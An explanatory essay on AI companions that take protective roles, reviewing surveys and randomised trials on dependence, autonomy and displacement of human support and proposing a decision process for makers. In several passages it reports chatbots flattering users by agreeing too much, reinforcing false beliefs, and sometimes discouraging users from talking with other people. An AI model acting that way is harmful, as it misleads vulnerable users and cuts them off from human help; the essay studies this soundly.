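# AI companions with protective roles: designing against dependence, loss of autonomy and displacement of human support

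## What protective companions do and why protection can backfire

An AI companion is a conversational system, or a robot containing one, that a user treats as a continuing social partner. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI sell these systems as friends or romantic partners. Some people also make a companion out of a general assistant such as ChatGPT by telling it about their day, every day. A companion has a protective role when one of its functions is to keep the user from harm. Examples include a bedside device that calls its owner's daughter if the owner isn't up by ten, and a chatbot that a widower uses because he is lonely in the evenings.

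A companion can protect someone only if that person talks to it often and frankly. But talking to it this way may also make them dependent on it, weaken their control over their own life, and take the place of other people.

### Terms

Protective companions tend to serve vulnerable users, meaning people who are more likely to come to harm, or less able to protect their own interests, because of age, illness, isolation, distress or impaired capacity. Vulnerability may be temporary. For example, a recently widowed man can be vulnerable to a fraudster he would have dismissed a year earlier.

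Reliance is regular use of a companion for help, and it may be healthy. A woman who asks her companion each morning which tablets are due relies on it much as she would on a pill box. Dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that persists without matching benefit or despite harm. If the same woman talks to the companion until three in the morning, arrives at work exhausted and has twice tried to stop, she is dependent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between healthy engagement and signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes emotional dependence in narrower, more clinical terms, as intense need and craving, with unhealthy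 submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts a six-part model of behavioural addiction to AI companions. The six signs are a companion that dominates daily thinking, use of it to manage mood, growing attachment, anxiety after quitting, disruption of offline life, and failed attempts to quit. Managing mood is a weak sign on its own, since anyone who feels better after a chat would show it.

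Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own judgements and run their own life, including the freedom to refuse help. A man with diabetes who eats cake despite his companion's warning is exercising autonomy. Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity, which means having values and motives that are one's own, and agency, which means having the freedom and opportunity to act on them. Both depend on competence, which consists of understanding, planning and self-regulation. This division helps in judging companions because a system can leave a user free to act while gradually changing what the user wants.

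Displacement occurs when a user gives the companion time, disclosures or requests for help that would otherwise have gone to other people. A small example is a student who talks through a break-up with a chatbot and so never rings her brother.

### Kinds of protective role

The least demanding protective role is relieving loneliness, which only requires the companion to be good company. Detecting a crisis is harder, because the system must notice signs in ordinary talk that someone may be planning suicide, losing touch with reality or about to hurt another person, and then steer the user towards help. Safety monitoring at home covers falls, missed medicines and unusual silences, usually for someone who lives alone, and may need sensors as well as conversation. A companion can also warn about scams and abuse, for instance when the user mentions that a new online friend has asked for gift cards.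 Finally, it can alert relatives or other contacts to any of these concerns. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, for example, notifies a person the user has chosen.

It matters who assigned the role. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, distinguishes therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured health programme, from companion-first systems, which their makers frame around an ongoing relationship, and from general assistants that users repurpose for emotional support. The maker of a therapeutic chatbot or companion-first product has chosen its role and can test the product for it. When a user quietly starts relying on a general assistant as a confidant or to watch over them at night, it may be untested for that role, and there may be no one ready to step in.

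Users often assign these roles themselves. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. It found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. Nearly a fifth had named their chatbot. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for social needs. Some people never decide on the role. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which users slid into a relationship with an assistant they had opened for work.

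A protective role does not guarantee that a companion is harmless. Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, extracted 8,207 interactions between people and companions, and sorted the companions into ten roles, including "guardian" and "coach". Posters credited both with practical benefits. Yet signs of disruption to relationships and personal goals appeared more often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with other roles. These percentages are weak evidence about users in general, because people who post on Reddit about their companions are an unusual group and the researchers inferred the signs from text without clinical diagnosis.

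Users sometimes give an AI a protective role before its maker does. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, then in 2025 worked with more than 170 clinicians on how it responds to suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and heavy emotional reliance.

### The same feature in the first week and the sixth month

Li and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with models becoming fluent and responsive to emotion. Companies then add names, voices, memory and a relationship to the product. Some users respond by confiding in the companion and relying on it, and good or bad outcomes follow. The example of an invented user shows how one design can lead to both.

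Martin is 61, lives alone and works from home. His sister lives two hours away. Every night at about eleven he talks to a companion on his phone.

A companion's constant availability can feed dependence by removing the occasions on which a user would have practised coping or tried someone else. For example, a man might talk to a companion app at one in the morning, when his sister is asleep and the surgery is shut, and get through a night he would otherwise have spent drinking. In the first week, this availability is what helps him most. By the sixth month he has had some 180 of these nights and no longer knows whether he could get through one without the app. When it goes down for an evening, he does not sleep.

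Martin also has to trust the companion, or its warnings won't help him. In the first week he mentions a caller who says his savings are at risk. The companion advises him to hang up and ring the bank's own number, and he does. But after it helps him with the scam, he begins to trust it on other matters too. Six months later he asks whether to take a part-time job in town and whether his sister was rude on the phone, and he acts on the answers with little thought of his own. This puts his autonomy at risk, especially if the companion tends to side with him. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 46% of companion users had complete or a lot of trust in the information and advice they got from AI, and 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

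Martin also confides in the companion. In the first week he types that he sometimes cannot see the point of going on, which he has told nobody, and the companion can now give him the number of a crisis line. By the sixth month, typing to it has become a substitute for telling anyone else. When his sister asks how he is, he says fine, because he has already told the companion, so the one person who would drive over knows less than she did in the spring. This is displacement, and it is hard to measure. In the same survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and one respondent described putting on a fake smile for friends and family while confiding a depression to the chatbot. Such confiding displaces human support only if the person would otherwise have told someone.

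Memory strengthens all of these effects over time. Early on, it spares Martin from explaining his divorce every night. It also helps the companion protect him, because signs of danger can be subtle and spread across many messages. A companion that remembered nothing from one night to the next would miss a slow decline. OpenAI calls recognising risk that only becomes clear over time a difficult, long-term challenge. After six months, though, everything the companion remembers also makes it harder to leave, because a new friend or therapist would know none of it. In written answers published with Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one user trusted AI because "he's completely aware of who I am".

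Taking the features away is not a simple remedy, because a companion that closed at midnight would have failed Martin in his first week. Adding protection is also difficult. Another respondent valued AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Such a person may stop sharing these feelings with a companion that starts to act on them.

Martin's decline is not inevitable. He might use the companion to rehearse a difficult call to his sister and then make the call. Bengio and colleagues note that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence. Most users do not seem to be drifting away from people. In the American survey, 59% would rather talk with friends or family and 11% with AI, while 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with others.

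Those averages cover a broad group, but protective roles are aimed at people who are doing badly. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, 5% said they would go first to a chatbot with their feelings or personal problems. The share was 16% among the least happy children, who most need protection, and 2% among the happiest.

### How many people are involved

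Estimates of companion use range from 4% to 72%, and much of the spread comes from how pollsters word the question and whom they ask. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) has the narrowest count. In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 10% said they ever used them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

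Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that 27% of adult internet users had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. It had interviewed 4,268 people. Only 20% of those users had turned to AI when feeling lonely. That is roughly 5% of online adults, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried a companion at least once and that over half used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used companions for social interaction or relationships. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 American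 teenagers in the autumn of 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% of them used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

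Far fewer users show signs of crisis, but the absolute numbers are large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. Bengio and colleagues, who assumed fewer weekly users, estimated that about 490,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

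These estimates are rough. The conversations are so rare that small changes in method substantially affect the totals, OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and one person can fall into several groups. The percentages also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people in distress use every popular service. But they are enough to establish that people in crisis use a general assistant of this size every week, whether or not its maker wanted it to have a protective role.

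### What kind of evidence there is

Surveys link AI use to loneliness among young people. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend. Both organisations warn that their surveys are observational, so they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to use AI or AI use makes them lonelier.

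An observational study records what people already do and how they fare, without assigning them to groups. It can show that loneliness and AI use are correlated, but loneliness may lead people to use AI, AI use may deepen loneliness, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may cause both.

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, such as a month with a companion or a month with a paper diary. This tends to make the groups similar at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the condition.

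A standardised effect is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. It lets readers compare studies that used different questionnaires. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the companion group's average ends 2 points lower than the other group's, the effect is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

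Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence on companions early and mixed. Some studies associate heavy use with more loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The outcome appears to vary with the user, the design and the pattern of use. Bengio and colleagues also cite studies in which existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use, which would make heavy users look worse off even if companions had no effect on them.

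Li and colleagues found the strongest evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots, which can reduce symptoms over a short period in some settings. Evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness for long is still emerging. A company that defends its companion by citing a depression trial of a therapeutic chatbot has therefore shown very little about how six months of nightly conversation would affect someone like Martin.

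## Deciding whether a companion should take the role

Before designing safeguards, a maker has to find out whether the companion protects its users better than the support they would otherwise have. A lonely man may feel better with a companion than alone, and better still with a volunteer who rings every week. If a volunteer is available, the maker should compare the companion with the volunteer's calls rather than with being alone.

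### People with nobody to call

The case for a protective role begins with the shortage of human help. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, cites a national study of US psychiatry practices in which only 18.5% of psychiatrists could see new patients and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. Even in high-income countries, between 35.5% and 50.3% of serious cases of mental illness had gone untreated in the previous year. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers behind the treatment chatbot Therabot, estimates in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. People who do have a therapist can rarely reach one in the middle of the night.

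Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis. They defined a crisis broadly, as acute distress that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. They recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation, and received 53 valid responses from American adults. Each respondent described what set off one memorable episode, why they chose AI, what they asked it for and what they did next. Only four described active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot. The researchers also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and ten advocates for groups such as young people and rural communities.

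About 17 of the 53 (32%) said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time. Some of these people had a regular therapist but could not reach them, presumably because of the hour. Others could have told someone but did not want to. A third of respondents feared that people would judge them, and 26% did not want to be a burden. For one person, the crisis was about their boyfriend, who was their only support.

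A designer should distinguish between a user who has nobody awake to call and one who is ashamed to call a friend who is awake. Only in the second case could the companion replace a call that the user might make with some encouragement.

After the chat, 60% of respondents took a step that Ajmani and colleagues count as positive: 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep. Nobody called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one respondent found the repetition frustrating.

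These accounts show that a crisis can end well when someone uses a chatbot, but not how often it does. The survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis, and 79% of them were satisfied with it. People who died in a crisis could not respond, and people who felt worse afterwards may not have wanted to. The survey also had no comparison group, and many crises ease overnight whatever the person does.

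In an older survey, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% were lonely and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Thirty students (3%) wrote, without being prompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

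Thirty such statements deserve attention, and a direct question might have produced more. But none of these students could know what they would have done without Replika. The sample also left out anyone who had stopped using the app within a month or who had died. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias, and they describe what the thirty reported inconsistently. In one place they write that Replika halted suicidal thoughts, and in another that it prevented an attempt.

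Replika has also changed since Maples and colleagues collected their data in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. At the time, it mixed generated text with scripts by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. The scripts and referrals may account for some of the benefit users reported. The survey is a reason to take possible benefits seriously, but a company can't use it as evidence for a companion it launches in 2026.

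### Loneliness in randomised trials

Suicide attempts are too rare for a small trial to measure. Loneliness is common, and several teams have run randomised trials to see whether companions relieve it.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) recruited 601 people online and assigned each to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways: talking to a chatbot, talking to a chatbot that posed as a person, talking to another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. They excluded many people for failing a confusingly worded check and others for seeing through the deception, which left 227 for analysis. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after a conversation with either the chatbot or a person. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing, and YouTube made no significant difference. The results held when the researchers included the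 people who had failed the check.

They then ran the experiment for a week. One group of 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, while a control group of 362 only reported how lonely they felt. On average, a chat lowered loneliness by about 6 points, a standardised effect of 0.2. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, at least as fast as in the chatbot group. The chatbot gave people some relief each day, with no sign that the relief accumulated. The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers to "momentary reductions".

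In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, with 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for a businesslike assistant running on the same model. How heard people felt explained more of this gap than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. These results suggest that a maker who wants to relieve loneliness has to build in much of the warmth that may later make the companion hard to give up.

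Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues (2026) tested whether daily contact with such a chatbot makes people less lonely over time. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have just left their friends and family. Every day for two weeks, some texted another first-year student whom the researchers had picked at random, others chatted with a bot named Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. According to Li's thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), the team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

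Sam's designers made a serious attempt to build a good companion. Ruo-Ning Li tells Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that the team drew on decades of research into what makes a friend supportive. They designed Sam to acknowledge feelings, respond warmly to good news, ask follow-up questions and return to things the student had mentioned on earlier days, such as a barbecue.

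Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Loneliness fell by about 9% in the peer group and by about 2% among both the chatbot users and the students who wrote their one sentence, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, and Ruo-Ning Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller.

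The researchers used a GPT model to rate some 2,000 daily conversations and found that Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' messages did, so greater kindness does not explain why the peers did better. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Ruo-Ning Li suspects that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite you to a games night. When the team left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the peer group carried on, against 14% of the chatbot group and 3% of the journal group. About a third of the peer group exchanged contact details.

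The trial has limits that matter for protective roles. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have given them an advantage. Most participants were also not very lonely at the start. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, told UBC News that students have many chances to meet people and that companions might still be valuable to someone more isolated. The trial also found no evidence that Sam made anyone lonelier.

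In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a slightly longer test of a commercial companion, Replika. They assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, relationships or social health, a measure that covers friendships, belonging and support. Replika was not especially habit-forming either. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing.

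Guingrich and Graziano also found that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family, but their social health scores showed no such pattern. This is a reason to be careful with testimonials, since a user can sincerely believe that a companion has improved their social life when a questionnaire shows no change.

However, this trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 155 people in two groups, it would miss a standardised effect of 0.2 about three times in four. The researchers also asked the Replika users not to disclose sensitive information, for their own security. This sensible precaution removed much of the confiding through which a companion might help. The researchers found no difference in reported social impact between 31 more vulnerable Replika users and 47 less vulnerable ones, but groups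 this small provide little reassurance about a product aimed at vulnerable people.

### Why the findings differ

The trials' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the teams measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues measured it in the minutes after a chat, when relief should be greatest. The other two teams asked about it at the end of two or three weeks. Something that gives only brief comfort, such as a hot bath, would probably do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

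Studies also differ in what they compare a companion with. A companion does well against being made to do nothing for 15 minutes, which made people lonelier, but it doesn't stand out against writing a sentence in a journal or doing a daily crossword, because these also give people a small routine and something to do.

Two of the trials compared a chatbot with a human stranger and got different results. In the 15-minute experiment, the chatbot helped people about as much as the stranger did, but in the two-week student trial it helped less. The difference in length probably explains much of this. The stranger in the short experiment was another online worker, and contact ended with the session. In the student trial, the stranger was the same person every day, going through the same first term on the same campus, and could become a friend.

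Finally, the participants were online workers, first-year students and paid volunteers, not the people for whom companies usually propose protective companions, and the researchers chose the activity for them. People who seek out a companion after a bereavement may benefit more from it or depend on it more. I expect both, in different people, but these trials can't show whether that is true.

None of the trials covered here followed companion users for longer than three weeks. The longer-term evidence is observational. 404 Media describes a study in which Dunn's laboratory surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who reported more chatbot use tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. Both effects were small, and Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, cautions that other changes in people's lives could explain them.

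### Systems built for treatment

Chatbots that deliver treatment have had better results. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on a trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave some of them access to the chatbot and put the rest on a waiting list. Among users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

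Those percentages describe how far Therabot's users improved, and some of them would have improved anyway. The evidence that Therabot helped is that its users did better than people on a waiting list, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports. This comparison can still overstate the treatment's effect, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and the difference may partly reflect attention and hope. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls the trial encouraging and recommends larger ones with active comparison groups, in which the other participants also get something to do.

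Other treatment chatbots show a similar pattern. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their behaviour. Depression consistently fell over the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed.

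This work shows that a chatbot can help people who are ill, which the loneliness trials alone gave no reason to expect. But Therabot's developers trained it on material drawn from established psychotherapy and tested it on specific conditions using defined measures. They contrast it with companion chatbots, which can be highly engaging but have not been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms. They also warn that without oversight by clinicians, generative AI can become dangerous to someone in a crisis. To claim similar benefits, a company would have to copy the training, testing and oversight, and its product would then be a treatment.

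### Is something better than nothing?

Since the evidence for companions is thin, their defenders often argue more simply that people have no other help and something is better than nothing. In a careful version of this argument, Jacobson says that nothing replaces in-person care, but there are far too few providers, and software could work alongside them.

The argument that a companion is better than nothing holds only if the user would otherwise get no help, using the companion is better than getting no help, and offering it does not reduce the human help that people can get.

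Some users really would have no support without a companion, like the one-third of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents who had nobody within reach. But institutions tend to say there is no alternative when they mean that they have not organised one. In the student trial, pairing lonely first-years with each other worked best, and it costs very little. Before the trial, a university might have said that a lonely first-year had no alternative to a chatbot at midnight.

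Whether a companion is better than no support depends on the harm. For brief distress it probably is, since people who sat alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes felt worse, while people who talked to a chatbot felt better. For ordinary loneliness over a few weeks, the trials have found no advantage over a diary or a word game. A companion can also be worse than no support for someone with a settled false belief. Grohol notes that general chatbots tend to agree with users, especially when users are confident or emotionally invested, and people with such beliefs are usually both.

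The main reply to the argument is that a cheap substitute can remove the pressure to provide human help. Suppose a university has 400 students waiting for counselling. The list is embarrassing and parents complain about it. The university buys a companion, many of the students feel a little better after each chat, and half of them drop off the list. The next year, the counselling budget looks generous, and 200 students have gone without a counsellor although nobody decided that they should.

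Something similar may happen within one person. Loneliness is unpleasant, which pushes people to seek company. Ruo-Ning Li worries that chatbots could remove this incentive, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) is consistent with that concern. Yet in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, though not after three. If the companion was reducing their desire for company, the effect did not show in the first two weeks.

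The evidence that institutions will cut human help is weaker still. Ajmani and colleagues warn that chatbots could absorb the mental health needs of communities with little access to care, and they call for audits of who uses them in crises, but they have not measured this risk. The shortage of care is also much older than chatbots, and decades of public pressure have not fixed it. Grohol cites federal projections that the United States will be short of about 43,800 psychiatrists and 99,800 psychologists by 2038. Refusing people a chatbot's help in order to keep up that pressure would leave them without help now for the sake of a reform that may never come.

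So the reply justifies setting conditions for whoever buys the companion, but not a ban. A university or health service should keep people on the waiting list while they use the companion, still count them as people without care, and pay for it with money that would not otherwise have gone to staff. A buyer who won't agree to these conditions probably wants the companion to replace a person.

### Making the decision

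A maker can decide in four steps, illustrated here with Martin, the 61-year-old from the previous section who talks to a companion every night.

The first step is to name the harm precisely enough to count it. "Martin is struggling" is too vague. He faces at least two harms: nights when he might drink heavily or think about ending his life, and loneliness that has lasted for years. These need separate decisions because a companion might help with one and do nothing for the other.

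The next step is to write down what the user would realistically do without the companion, and what else the same money could buy. At one in the morning, Martin's sister is asleep. A crisis line may be open, but he has never rung one, and the crisis survey gives little reason to think a chatbot could persuade him to, so his realistic alternative is drinking. For the loneliness he has more options, including a regular call with his sister, a walking group or a volunteer visitor. If he has turned all of these down, the record should include that and his reasons.

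The maker of a general assistant faces a different choice at this step. People in crisis already talk to ChatGPT in large numbers, and anything it writes back, including a refusal, is a response to someone in distress. It is therefore more useful for OpenAI to compare possible responses with each other than with no response at all.

The third step is to estimate the benefit over that alternative, using evidence from a similar system used by similar people for a similar length of time. For Martin's bad nights, the 15-minute experiment and the crisis accounts suggest that some relief is likely. Nobody has measured whether companions prevent drinking or suicide attempts, and the maker has to state that in the estimate. For his long-term loneliness, the best current estimate of the benefit over several weeks is close to zero. The maker could offer the companion for the nights as a trial and stop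 advertising it as a remedy for loneliness. Martin may still enjoy talking to it, which is a good reason to sell it to him as entertainment. If user satisfaction or time spent in the app is the only evidence of benefit, that is a bad sign, since people may like a companion that leaves them as lonely as before.

The last step is to set the condition for withdrawing the role before launch, while the company has no subscribers to lose. The condition needs a measure, a threshold, a date and a named person with the power to act on it. For a companion meant to help users through bad nights, the company might compare its users after three months with a group who received something simpler, such as a written crisis plan and a page to write on. If the companion's users are no less distressed the next morning than that group, or if fewer of them have told another person about their bad nights, the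 company withdraws the role. It stops presenting the companion as protection and tells users, and anyone who relied on the companion to watch over them, that it no longer does so.

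## Setting how warm and personal the companion is

After deciding to give a companion a protective role, its maker has to decide how much it should behave like a friend. It could joke, mention its own bad day and say it has been looking forward to the evening's chat, or it could keep to a plain, professional manner. De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring manner relieved more loneliness, but it may also make a companion harder to give up.

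### How dependence forms

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can want something without much liking it, as when a smoker lights a twentieth cigarette he barely enjoys. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, start from the idea that dependence can emerge when people keep wanting something they like less and less. In severe cases, people pursue it despite harm. More often, it takes up time they would have spent sleeping, exercising or seeing friends.

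Relief can keep people wanting to use a companion, because they tend to repeat whatever stopped an unpleasant feeling, even if they take little pleasure in it. Martin has bad nights at irregular intervals, and each time a chat makes him feel better within minutes. If that relief doesn't build up from day to day, as it didn't in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, the bad feeling comes back and he has a reason to open the app again.

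Chatbot training can add to the problem because developers commonly use people's ratings of single replies or short conversations. Someone who rates one warm reply can't know whether they would still enjoy that tone after a month, or miss it if it stopped. Training on such ratings therefore favours whatever pleases people at first.

### An experiment with five levels of warmth

Kirk and colleagues tested how people respond over time to "relationship-seeking" behaviour. This covers humanlike cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and steps that build a relationship, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

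The researchers altered the model's internal processing to vary this behaviour precisely. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. The researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Adding the vector to the activations at a middle layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

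A multiplier, λ (lambda), sets how much of the vector is added to the model. At λ = 1 the researchers added one full copy, at λ = −1 they subtracted one, and at λ = 0 they left the model unchanged. They also used λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5. Strongly steered models mostly kept their style when simulated users asked them to change it. They shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions shifted by about four. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking as λ rose and that its replies stayed coherent.

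The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census by age, gender and race. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the five versions and was to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker than comparisons within them.

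Over the month, people rated the warmer versions (λ above 0) as 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones (λ below 0), on 100-point scales. But the engagement gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the warmer versions and came to enjoy the colder ones more than they had at first. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.

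The results for wanting were different. Every week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This sadness, which the researchers call separation distress, was 6 points higher with the warmer versions. It also rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warmer versions, mostly because of the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, their sense that the model understood them declined. By the end, users of the warmer versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

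The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% chose to do it. The odds of choosing a goodbye were about double those after a single session.

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, including loneliness. Chats with the warmer versions slightly improved people's mood, but this benefit faded over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved a little and the emotional-topics group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect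 that emotional chats did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

The trial is a limited guide for makers of protective companions. The researchers paid people from the general population to chat briefly on a schedule, and someone who seeks out a companion at one in the morning may respond more strongly. The trial used Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024 that was much smaller than the leading systems even when the trial ran. People may become more or less attached to newer companions.

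### Why the moderate dose had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment, demand for future companionship and the sense that the model was a friend all peaked at a dose of λ = 0.5, and the full dose had less effect. This is unlike most addictions, where a larger dose usually brings more dependence.

Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. On this reading, users enjoy a friendly machine but are put off when it is too effusive or claims to have lived a life. Another explanation, that the full dose garbled the model's replies, is unlikely given the preliminary study. The uncanny valley explanation is still a guess, and a trial with five doses can only locate the peak roughly.

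Because attachment peaks at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, toning down a companion that users find cloying may make them more attached to it. Leaving a model's default tone unchanged isn't safe either. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, more than halfway to the peak.

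### How many more people would be affected

Averages can hide a minority who fare badly, so the researchers also tracked how much each person liked and wanted the model over the month. Both liking and wanting rose in 45% of participants, and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call decoupled dependency.

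This is a behavioural profile, not a diagnosis. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it can include both someone whose ratings barely changed and someone who was distraught at the end.

To compare versions, the researchers used the number needed to harm, which is how many people would have to use a riskier version for one additional person to show the profile. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the two groups.

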